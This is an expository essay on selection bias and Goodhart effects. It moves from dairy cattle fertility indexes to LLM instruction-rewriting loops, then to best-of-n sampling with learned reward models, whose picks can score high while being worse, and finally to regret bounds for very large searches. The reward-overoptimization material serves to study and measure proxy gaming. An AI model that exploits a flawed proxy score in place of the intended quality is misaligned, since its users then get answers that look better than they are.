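Fertility did recover. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle*, a 2018 review, reports that breeding values for pregnancy rate had improved over the previous 15 years, partly because the index now included fertility and partly because of DNA testing. Actual pregnancy rates rose faster than breeding values, which *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes to better management, including programmes that time insemination. The same review also reports that, in herds that managed all their cows alike, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility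 became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

Scandinavian breeders had included fertility in their indexes for decades. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, the fertility of Norwegian Red cows stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005, while dairy cattle elsewhere became less fertile. This compares different breeds in different countries, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two lines in Minnesota.

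VanRaden argues that choosing the right direction of selection matters more for real progress than improving its accuracy. But adding a trait to an index helps only to the extent that breeders can measure it. *Residual feed intake* is the feed a cow eats beyond what her size and milk production explain. Its economic value would justify 14.2% of the total weight in the current American index. In *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, VanRaden, Toghiani and colleagues (2025) calculate that its effective share is only 6.8%, because feed intake evaluations are less reliable than evaluations of most other traits.

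## Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Offspring on average match their parents' breeding values, but most changes to a text that already works make it worse. Someone improving a text by trial and error therefore has to decide which new version is best and whether to keep the old one instead.

A language model, a program that responds to written requests, follows instructions that developers place before each task. Small changes in wording can alter many of its answers, so developers let models propose new instructions and keep the ones that score best on a set of test questions. Hu and Tang (2026) test the normal model on such loops in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, a model from the Qwen family reads its current instructions and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instructions. The loop scores these versions on n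 test items and adopts the best one if it beats the current version on the same items.

The models had to sort questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sort messages from bank customers by topic (Banking77) or solve school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also held out 600 items per task, which the loops never used to choose rewrites. With these items, they could estimate a rewrite's true effect to within about two percentage points and check how much of each measured gain was real.

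### Why errors shrink with more test items

Each test item scores +1 if the rewrite gets it right and the current version gets it wrong, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average score over the n test items. The rewrite's true effect, Δ, is the difference in accuracy over all possible items, and q is the share of those items on which exactly one version is right. A score has mean Δ and its square has mean q, so its variance is v = q − Δ².

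The variances of n independent items add up to nv. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves an error variance of

e² = v/n.

In these experiments, v was between about 0.03 and 0.2. If v is 0.1, the error's standard deviation is 7.9 points with 16 items, 4.0 with 64 and 2.0 with 256. With 16 items, one answer changes the score by more than six points.

### Errors that all the rewrites share

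All four rewrites face the same items and the same current version. If the 16 items happen to include many that the current version gets wrong and rewrites tend to get right, all four will look better than they are. Hu and Tang therefore write the measured gain of rewrite k as

g_k = Δ_k + c + η_k,

where c is an error common to all the rewrites and η_k is specific to one of them. Their variances, e_c² and e_η², add up to e².

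Subtracting one rewrite's measured gain from another's gives

g_j − g_k = (Δ_j − Δ_k) + (η_j − η_k).

The shared error c cancels when two rewrites are compared, so it can't change which one wins. But the loop adopts the winner only if Δ + c + η is above zero, and c has its full effect on that test. Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other's also shows how large each part of the error is. The difference contains two specific errors, one from each rewrite, so half of its error variance is e_η², the variance of the specific error η. In the experiments, the specific part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance.

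Within a round, only the specific part of the error affects the shrinkage factor. If the rewrites' true effects have standard deviation s and the specific error has standard deviation e_η, then on average a fraction s²/(s² + e_η²) of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite is real. With s = 3 points and a total error of e = 6 points, the best-scoring of four rewrites leads by an average of 6.9 points when all the error is specific, and 1.4 of those points are real. If half of the error variance is shared, the measured lead falls to 5.3 points but the real lead rises to 1.8.

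The blogger who simulated the thirty charities found the same pattern. Each charity's error was a weighted average of a global error, drawn once for all thirty, and its own local error, both with a standard deviation of 200 lives. When the global error had all the weight, every estimate was off by the same amount, so the ranking was perfect, and the overstatement averaged zero. At intermediate weights, the more weight the global error had, the smaller the overstatement and the better the chosen charity.

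Sharing explains only part of this improvement. Equal weights also reduce the total error from 200 to 141 lives, because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. According to the formulas for thirty charities, that reduction alone lowers the overstatement from 365 to 236 lives. Sharing half of the remaining error variance then lowers it to 144.

An error shared by all the candidates affects a decision only when the winner is compared with something outside the ranking. Here, the loop compares it with the current instructions.

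### How much better must a rewrite score?

Let μ be the mean true effect of a proposed rewrite, which is negative if most proposals do harm. If the errors are independent, with no shared part, the shrinkage formula gives a rewrite with measured gain g an expected true effect of

μ + λ(g − μ), where λ = s²/(s² + e²).

Adopting the rewrite is worthwhile if this is positive, which means that g must exceed μ − μ/λ. Since 1/λ = 1 + e²/s², the threshold is

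−μe²/s².

Suppose μ = −3, s = 3 and e = 6 points. The threshold is 3 × 36/9 = 12, so a rewrite must score 12 points better than the current version before it is worth adopting. If it scores only 10 points better, its true value is on average 0.4 points lower than the current version's. The threshold is this high because λ is only 0.2. A rewrite that scores 12 points better is 15 points above the average proposal, and a fifth of that lead, 3 points, only just makes up for the average harm.

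Adopting every rewrite that scores better is the best rule only if μ is zero. If rewrites help on average, the threshold is negative, and the chooser should accept some that score slightly worse. An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem, because its threshold is a fixed multiple of e whatever μ and s are.

The adoption rule also makes the winner's measured gain more misleading. Suppose a rewrite is truly e points worse than the current version, where e is the standard deviation of the test error. The error averages zero over all possible tests, but the rewrite passes only when the error is greater than +e. This happens 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53e. With e = 6, a rewrite that does 6 points of harm appears, on average, to be about 3 points better when it passes. More harmful rewrites need larger errors to pass, so the test overrates them by more when they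 do.

For four rewrites per round, with μ = −3 and s = 3 as before, the normal model gives these results for a loop that adopts the best rewrite whenever its score is higher:

| Test items | Error e | Best threshold | Rounds with an adoption | Measured gain when adopted | True gain when adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 | 12 | 80% | +5.5 | −1.3 |
| 64 | 3 | 3 | 67% | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 56% | +2.1 | +1.1 |

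With 16 items, the loop adopts a rewrite in four rounds out of five and records an improvement each time, but its instructions get worse on average. With 256 items, the same simple rule works fairly well. The threshold is proportional to 1/n because e² is proportional to 1/n.

In the extreme case, s is zero and all rewrites are equally harmful. Choosing among them then makes no difference, and each rewrite adopted lowers the true value by |μ| points while the loop records a gain. Hu and Tang identify this as regressional Goodhart.

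### How well the normal model predicted the results

Hu and Tang first measured how good the proposed rewrites were. The loops began with a single sentence, such as "Classify the question.", and the first rewrites often improved on it (75% to 100% of them did on TREC). In later rounds, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current version, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. A single value of μ therefore can't describe a whole run.

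To check the shrinkage factor, they repeatedly split the held-out items into a small test and a remainder. They picked each round's best rewrite on the small test, then measured its lead over the round's average on both parts, using the remainder to estimate the real lead. When the small test had 16 items, the lead on the remainder was 1% to 51% of the lead on the test. In one setting, the rewrites' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the formula implies that at most about 3% of a lead measured on 16 items could be real.

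Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 items, the normal model's prediction of this ratio was off by 0.064 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve reduced the average error to 0.034. Some rewrites were disastrous, which made extreme effects more common than a bell curve predicts. These rewrites probably inflated s without making the good ones easier to tell apart. The agreement supports the formula but isn't a forecast, since s and the errors came from the same runs. The agreement also concerns only the winner's lead over the other rewrites, not its gain over the current version.

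The next comparison did concern that gain, with μ and s taken from separate earlier runs. With 16 test items, 21 loops adopted a rewrite in the first round, and the measured gain exceeded the true gain by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0, but would have predicted 6.0 without the allowance for acceptance. The average excess was 3.2 points with 64 items, where the model predicted 3.8, and 0.1 points with 256 items, where it predicted 1.3.

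The close match with 16 items is partly luck. For the smaller model on TREC, the overstatement was 1.9 points instead of the predicted 5.9, and on Banking77 it was 12.9 instead of 7.0. Each of these averages covers only four to six adoptions, and even the overall average could be off by three or four points. Hu and Tang added this analysis after the runs and claim only that the predictions are right on average.

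### Using the same test items again

These predictions assume new test items in every round. Developers usually reuse one small set, as Hu and Tang did, so after the first adoption the current version is in place partly because of luck on those same items.

Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 50% but got 10 of the 16 items right. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 56% would typically get 9 right, so the loop would reject it in this round and every later one. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. It acts as a hidden threshold that blocks harmful rewrites as well as good ones.

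With 16 items, later adoptions overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 implied by the model for fresh items. This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it, since the net effect depends on how much of the current version's luck the rewrites share. The overstatements still add up, because each one raises the score the loop reports for its current version.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before testing the total effect, with eight runs in each of four settings. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

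A larger test also led to better instructions on TREC, where the true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. A larger test did not clearly help on GSM8K, perhaps because the loops gained little there at any test size.

Drawing new items in every round would stop the current version from keeping a lucky score from one round to the next. In one small trial with 64 items, loops that did this adopted twice as many rewrites as loops that reused their items, but gained 14.4 points compared with 21.3. The trial had only three runs of each kind, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the idea that lock-in protects a loop from some harmful changes.

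Hu and Tang found the same problem outside these loops when they ran GEPA, a program that evolves instructions and returns the version with the best score on a reused set. Starting from already good instructions and using 16 items, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. The normal model predicted overstatements of 15.2 and 12.2 points, well below the actual 23.4 and 20.9. One likely reason is that GEPA had already selected the versions in its pool using the same items.

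Other teams also report smaller gains on fresh items than on the items used for selection, though the size of the gap varies. In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the chosen instructions scored 5.9 points higher than the originals on the selection items but 0.1 points higher on fresh items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 rewritten prompts gained an average of 7.9 points during optimisation and 5.2 on fresh items, so about two thirds of the gain was real.

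*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large a gain luck alone could produce. For k candidates that are no better than the original, its formula is e·√(2 ln k), which overestimates the gain when k is small. In a run with nine candidates and 100 items, the formula gives 3.8 points, while the paper's simulation gives a median of 2.6. Replacing the square root with the expected maximum, m_9 = 1.49, gives 2.7. The run's measured gain of 1.3 points was smaller than all of these figures, and it disappeared on fresh items. Another run gained 6.0 points, more than luck would usually produce with its three candidates, and that gain carried over to fresh items.

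### Stricter rules for adoption

Hu and Tang tested a rule based on the threshold formula, taking μ and s from earlier runs and allowing for shared errors. For single decisions on 16 fresh items, the rule did 0.77 points better per decision than adopting whichever version scored higher, mainly because it adopted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. More than half of the rewrites it adopted were still harmful.

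Over whole runs, the advantage disappeared. With 16 reused items, loops with the corrected rule ended 2.1 points below the simple loops, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Loops with another rule chose a rewrite on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. They ended 1.6 points below the simple loops, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, loops that used an ordinary significance test missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of the available gain.

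The formula is still correct for a single choice on fresh items with known μ and s. A real loop involves many linked decisions, and lock-in may already act as a threshold, so that a second threshold mainly blocks improvements. The corrected rule also depends on good estimates of μ and s. It did significantly worse than the simple rule on GSM8K, where those estimates came from a single earlier run.

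*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports much better results for a strict rule. The rule treats each comparison as a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. For each item on which the two versions differ, the stake grows by half if the rewrite is right and shrinks by half if the current version is right. The loop adopts the rewrite once the stake reaches 20. If the rewrite is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

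In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction whose removal would bring a large gain. Removing it was the only change adopted under the strict rule in each of five runs, while 30% to 42% of the changes adopted under the simple rule brought no measurable improvement. In another experiment, where no large gain was available, 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes were adopted per run under the simple rule.

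The two studies differ partly in the size of the available improvements. Reaching a stake of 20 takes at least eight wins, which is easy when a single edit raises accuracy by more than 50 points but rare when a modest improvement is tested on 16 items. In Hu and Tang's single decisions with 16 items, requiring a stake of 20 avoided the simple rule's average loss of 0.47 points but gained only 0.02. The simple rule also made the weakest model 4.9 points worse in ZayxShawn's study, but this kind of decline did not recur in Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs.

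### Measuring the final gain on fresh data

Even if no rule improves the choice, a developer can correct the forecast. Hu and Tang tried two corrections for loops with 16 items. The gains these loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. One correction, shrinking each adopted rewrite's lead over the others, removed nearly all of the average bias but left a root-mean-square error of 10.7 points. This shrinkage can't remove the error that all the rewrites share.

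Scoring the original and the final instructions on 64 unused items took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had already used. This removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as the average true gain in these runs, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, keep a separate pool of items for a related purpose. After the search ends, they repeatedly split the pool in two, much as in cross-fitting. They use one part to weight the shortlisted versions and the other to measure how well the weighted choice performs. This estimates how well the selection procedure performs, which may differ from the accuracy of the one version a developer finally uses.

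The basic correction may be enough if each round has new test subjects. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite a mental-health chatbot's instructions so that more users would return the next day. They tested the rewrites on the chatbot's users in eight rounds, randomly reassigning users each time. The measured gains of the adopted versions combined to an improvement of 29.4%.

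Zhu and colleagues then fitted a normal distribution to the effects of all 19 rewrites they tested, with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 1.9%. The typical measurement error was 3.1%. The version adopted in the first round had measured 5.9% better with an error of 5.0%, so its shrinkage factor was only 0.12 and its corrected gain was 1.6%. Correcting every round reduced the estimated total improvement to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. The chatbot's overall return rate rose by a similar 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

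Here the average proposal seems to have helped slightly, so the adoption threshold is negative. With these figures, the formula would accept a rewrite that measured up to 2.7% worse than the current version. However, 19 rewrites measured with such large errors can't establish that the average effect is above zero. If it is zero, the right rule is to adopt any rewrite that measures better than the current version.

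## Picking the best of many answers with a learned reward model

Developers can also select among a language model's answers instead of changing its instructions. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes n answers to the same question, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. Developers train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so that it learns to score the preferred answer higher. Its score is the proxy V, and the quality people would find if they checked an answer carefully is the true reward U.

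OpenAI describes this as perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that its answers score higher. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, where a model answered questions with the help of a web browser, the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, although each question took 64 times as much computation to answer. A computer can produce far more answers than a foundation can find charities, so n can be very large, and experiments have gone up to 60,000.

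### What normal error predicts

If true rewards and errors are independent and normal, the formula for thirty charities applies unchanged, and the chosen answer's true reward exceeds the average by (σ_U²/s)·m_n. The ratio σ_U/s is the correlation between score and true reward. Write r for this correlation, and the gain is

r·σ_U·m_n.

The same expression holds when the error is correlated with the true reward, as in the dairy example, as long as the two are jointly normal. A developer who knows r and σ_U can then predict the result for any n, and more answers always help if r is positive.

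Researchers usually plot such results against the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, which measures how far selection shifts the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. Each answer has one probability of being chosen by best-of-n and another of being produced by a single draw. KL is the average, over the answers that best-of-n picks, of the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

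For best-of-n, KL depends only on n. An answer that outscores a fraction u of all possible answers wins if the other n − 1 answers score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could have produced it, so selection makes it n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the average of ln u for the winner is −1/n. The result is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

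The formula is exact if no two answers ever tie. Real language models sometimes write the same answer twice, and selection then changes the distribution of answers less. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits Beirami and others with showing that the formula is an upper bound in general.

For large n, the expected maximum m_n is close to √(2·KL):

| Answers n | KL | √(2·KL) | m_n |
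|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.28 |

The ratio of the last two columns stays between 0.91 and 0.96, so the normal model predicts that true reward rises almost linearly with √KL. Going from 64 answers to 60,000 takes over 900 times as much work but doesn't quite double the gain.

No other method of selection could do much better for the same KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if true rewards are normal, the gain from any selection is at most σ_U·√(2·KL). They start from a general inequality, which in this case says that for any positive number t

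gain ≤ KL/t + tσ_U²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2·KL)/σ_U, where it equals σ_U·√(2·KL). Best-of-n with an error-free score comes within about 9% of this limit. An imperfect score multiplies this gain by r.

### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Finding the true reward of so many answers would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used the scores of another reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and tested them on the rest. All the models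 were from the GPT-3 generation.

A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the proxies picked among them. The gold score of the chosen answer rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues described the gold score, measured from its starting level, by

d(α − βd).

They chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted later results up to n = 60,000 well. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies.

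The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) If β were zero, the curve would be the straight line of the normal model.

Gao and colleagues relate the two parameters to the taxonomy of Manheim and Garrabrant. They observed that proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d, and interpreted the difference between that line's slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. A larger α means more true reward per unit of d, so α doesn't itself measure the harm. In the normal model, the difference between the two slopes is proportional to σ_ε²/s, as in the formula for the overstatement.

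Rescaling complicates this reading of α. Reward scores have no natural unit, and Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy to predict the gold model's preferences as accurately as possible. In the normal model, this would multiply the scores by roughly λ, the shrinkage correction, and the two lines would nearly coincide. Any large difference in slope that remained would need another explanation. The proxy scores also followed a slight curve that a straight line did not fit well.

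They attribute β mostly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection reaches unusual answers where the proxy relates differently to true value. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. They interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as greater robustness to such answers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

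In an appendix, Gao and colleagues derive the shrinkage formula for normal errors. They also show that it holds approximately for errors of any distribution if true rewards are normal and the errors are very small, because only the variance of the errors matters at that scale. Under the formula, expected gold reward rises steadily with the proxy score, so they conclude that the observed decline requires either a different kind of error or a different kind of Goodhart effect.

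If true reward U is normal, the bound of Aouad and colleagues applies to losses as well as gains, because −U is also normal. Losses can therefore grow no faster than linearly in d, but in the fitted formula they eventually grow with d². So if gold scores are normal across answers, the curve has to flatten somewhere beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

The paper also shows which answers a proxy with 12 million parameters picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, it picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the difference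 between the labels and what people want.

### Why independent normal error can't cause a peak

An extra answer changes the choice only if it scores higher than the current winner. With independent normal errors of constant variance, expected true reward rises with the score, as in the case of thirty charities. Each replacement is therefore an improvement on average, so expected true reward can't peak and then fall as answers are added. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that expected true reward also never falls with the score for any other error whose probability density has a concave logarithm, whatever the distribution of true rewards. Heavy-tailed errors don't have such a density, and Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso have analysed their effects.

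However, true reward can also fall when every error is normal, if bad answers have larger errors than good ones. Suppose half of the answers are right (U = 1) and half are wrong (U = 0). The errors have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, perhaps because some wrong answers look absurd and others are very persuasive. Among answers with score v, the odds of a right one are

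1.5·exp(−(v − 1)²/2 + v²/4.5).

For large v, the squared terms dominate and the odds fall towards zero. About 69% of answers with a score of 2 are right, compared with 37% at a score of 4 and 12% at a score of 5. Only about one in 390 answers reaches a score of 4, so the problem appears only when n is large.

The table compares this case with one in which every error has a standard deviation of 1.27. The correlation between score and correctness is 0.37 in both cases.

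| Answers n | Right, equal errors (approx.) | Right, larger errors for wrong answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 65% |
| 100 | 89% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 21% |

Gui and colleagues prove in general that if errors are normal but their variance depends on the true reward, the very highest scores come from the level of true reward with the largest error variance. If that level is below average, picking the highest-scoring of enough answers is worse than picking one at random.

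They simulated this with true rewards spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73 and larger errors for worse answers. When the correlation between score and true reward was 0.5, the true reward of the chosen answer peaked with four answers to pick from. By 512 answers it had fallen by 1.94, to below the average of a random pick. With a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at 32 answers and fell by 0.60. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, it showed no clear decline up to 512 answers. A higher correlation therefore delayed and reduced the decline within that range, but in theory the true reward eventually approaches the worst possible value in all these cases.

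Too little training data makes the true reward level off as selection gets harder, but doesn't by itself make it peak and then fall. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy is the expected true reward given all the available comparisons. Selecting harder on this proxy never lowers the average true reward, but the gain stops at about σ_U·√(2 ln M), where M is the number of comparisons relevant to the question. The average can fall only if the proxy differs from this expected value.

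They tested how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest gold reward reached at any number of answers grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. For the larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better. This is consistent with choosing among independent normal draws, but it concerns only the height of the peak in gold reward and doesn't show that the errors are normal beyond that peak.

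### Does true reward fall in current practice?

Gui and colleagues also tested real reward models on questions with checkable answers, so they didn't need a gold model. Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters, generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 arithmetic questions (GSM8K). Four open reward models scored the same answers, so any difference between the curves came from the scoring.

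When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight curves showed a statistically clear decline by n = 256. With the best of the four models on MATH-500, accuracy was still highest at 256 answers. In eight further tests, the reward models saw the answer without the question, and only one test showed a clear decline. In that test, the accuracy of one model's choices on MATH-500 peaked at four answers and was 6.0 percentage points lower at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Answers in the top 1% of that model's scores were right 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. The missing question may not be the whole cause, because the clear decline disappeared when Gui and colleagues replaced the question with a placeholder and kept the usual chat format.

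They then analysed published scores from 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the four highest-scoring answers were right less often than the average answer. All six involved writing code. One of these models did best when choosing between two answers and lost 5.9 points with 32. With three others, results got worse as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, and the losses were 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32 answers.

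In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found declines far more easily. They used a smaller language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and mainly an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project. To counter the decline, they subtracted a penalty for unfamiliar answers from each score. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, then used its prediction error on a new answer to measure how unfamiliar that answer was. The table gives the percentage of correct choices at the best n and at n = 512.

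| Task | Reward model alone | With penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On the two harder tasks, picking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy with the penalty improves steadily with n on GSM8K, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

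Both studies used the same 1-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues report that its choices got worse at large n, whereas Gui and colleagues found a drop of only 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. Their language models differed, as did the largest n (512 and 256). On Gui and colleagues' coding task, the answers one reward model ranked highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama 3 wrote them, but 12.7 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. Whether performance declines therefore depends on the combination of language model, reward model and task.

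Yu and colleagues support their method with a theoretical analysis that treats each answer as a list of normally distributed features. The true reward and the score are both weighted sums of these features, so they are normal too, but the score also counts features unrelated to true reward. Under suitable conditions, penalising those unrelated features improves on best-of-n by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √ln n. As n increases, the gap in true reward between the best answer and the one chosen with the penalty becomes negligible relative to the best answer's true reward.

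But score and true reward are jointly normal in this analysis, so plain best-of-n still gains r·σ_U·m_n. At a correlation of 0.7, this is 70% of the best possible gain for every n, and it never falls as n grows. The analysis explains why a penalty can help, but not why accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 71.5%.

### What a correlation says about large n

Correlation fully predicts the outcome only when true reward and score are jointly normal. For n = 2, the gain from choosing the higher-scoring of two answers is exactly twice the covariance between true reward and the score's percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. This holds for any distribution. Like correlation, this covariance depends on answers across the whole range of scores.

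With more answers, the outcome depends on a smaller part of that range. With 64 answers, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, and with 1,000, nearly two thirds come from the top 0.1%. A correlation measured on ordinary answers contains almost no information about answers that score this high. Suppose a reward model is badly wrong about the top 0.01% of answers and reliable otherwise. A bound proved by Gui and colleagues implies that this flaw changes the accuracy of best-of-10 by at most 0.1 percentage points, but with 100,000 answers, almost every winner comes from the flawed part.

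Even so, a low correlation is a useful warning. Across the 65 published combinations, Gui and colleagues tested how well the accuracy of the top four answers and *rank accuracy* each predicted where limiting n would clearly help. Rank accuracy measures how well a reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing scores 0.5. Given a random pair of cases, one where a limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, the top-four measure correctly identified which was which 98.3% of the time and rank accuracy 97.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The six reward models with bad top answers had rank accuracies between 0.39 and 0.54, so their overall rankings were also poor.

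The reverse inference is less safe. In the simulation with a correlation of 0.8, rank accuracy was 0.83, yet performance fell after 32 answers. Checking the highest-scoring answers directly would reveal such a decline only if it began within the number of answers collected. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a limited number of answers per question can rule out a later fall. Gao and colleagues extrapolated successfully from 1,000 answers to 60,000, but their formula included a term for the decline. A developer who has seen only the rising part of the curve can't estimate that term reliably.

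## A search over a vast number of options

A computer that both generates and scores plans could search far more options than the 60,000 answers in the best-of-n experiments. Writers on AI alignment worry that a powerful search will find the options whose value an imperfect proxy exaggerates most, a problem they call *Goodhart's curse*. According to a 2025 post on an online forum, the curse may be less severe than it sounds, because with normal errors regret is only about σ_ε√(2 ln n), which grows very slowly with the number of options, n.

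### Why the bound grows so slowly

Ben-Haim's argument implies that average regret is never larger than the overstatement if errors average zero. The overstatement is the winner's average error, and the winner's error can't exceed the largest of the n errors ε₁ to ε_n. Average regret is therefore at most the average value of the largest error.

Rigollet and Hütter's *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) gives a short proof of how large that can be. For any positive number s, e raised to s times the largest error is one of the n terms e^(sε_i), so it is no larger than their sum. Each term averages e^(s²σ_ε²/2) if the errors are normal. The exponential function curves upwards, so e raised to an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

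E[largest error] ≤ (ln n)/s + sσ_ε²/2.

The right side is smallest at s = √(2 ln n)/σ_ε, where it equals σ_ε√(2 ln n).

With σ_ε = 1, the bound is 5.3 for a million options and 21 for 10¹⁰⁰ options. The post added that smarter systems may also have more accurate proxies. To keep the bound the same for both searches, the error's standard deviation would have to fall to about a quarter of its original value.

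The proof assumes that the errors average zero whatever the true values are, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_ε. Errors with mean zero that are independent of true value meet the first condition. The errors don't have to be independent of each other, and the true values can have any distribution with a finite mean.

However, a bound on regret doesn't guarantee a gain. For thirty charities with errors of 50 lives, the bound is 130 lives, while the actual regret is 22. If true values are normal, the best option's lead over the average, σ_U·m_n, grows as slowly as the bound does. When σ_ε is as large as σ_U, regret could therefore equal the whole lead and still be within the bound. In the basic model, selection instead achieves the same share of the lead, √λ, for every n, but this result depends on assumptions that the bound doesn't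 need.

### Errors with heavier tails

*Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) notes that similar proofs work for some other kinds of tail, with different rates of growth. The table compares normal errors with exponential errors, whose chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and power-law errors, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³. For the exponential and power-law errors, it gives the level that one error in n exceeds on average.

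| Options | Normal, upper bound | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 5.3 | 14 | 100 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 21 | 230 | 2 × 10³³ |

Heavier tails also change how much of a high score is likely to come from true value and how much from error. Suppose the two have the same distribution and add up to 100. If both are standard normal, the probability density is proportional to e^(−2,500) when each is 50, and to e^(−5,000) when one is 100 and the other is 0. An even split is overwhelmingly more likely, so a high score reliably indicates high value.

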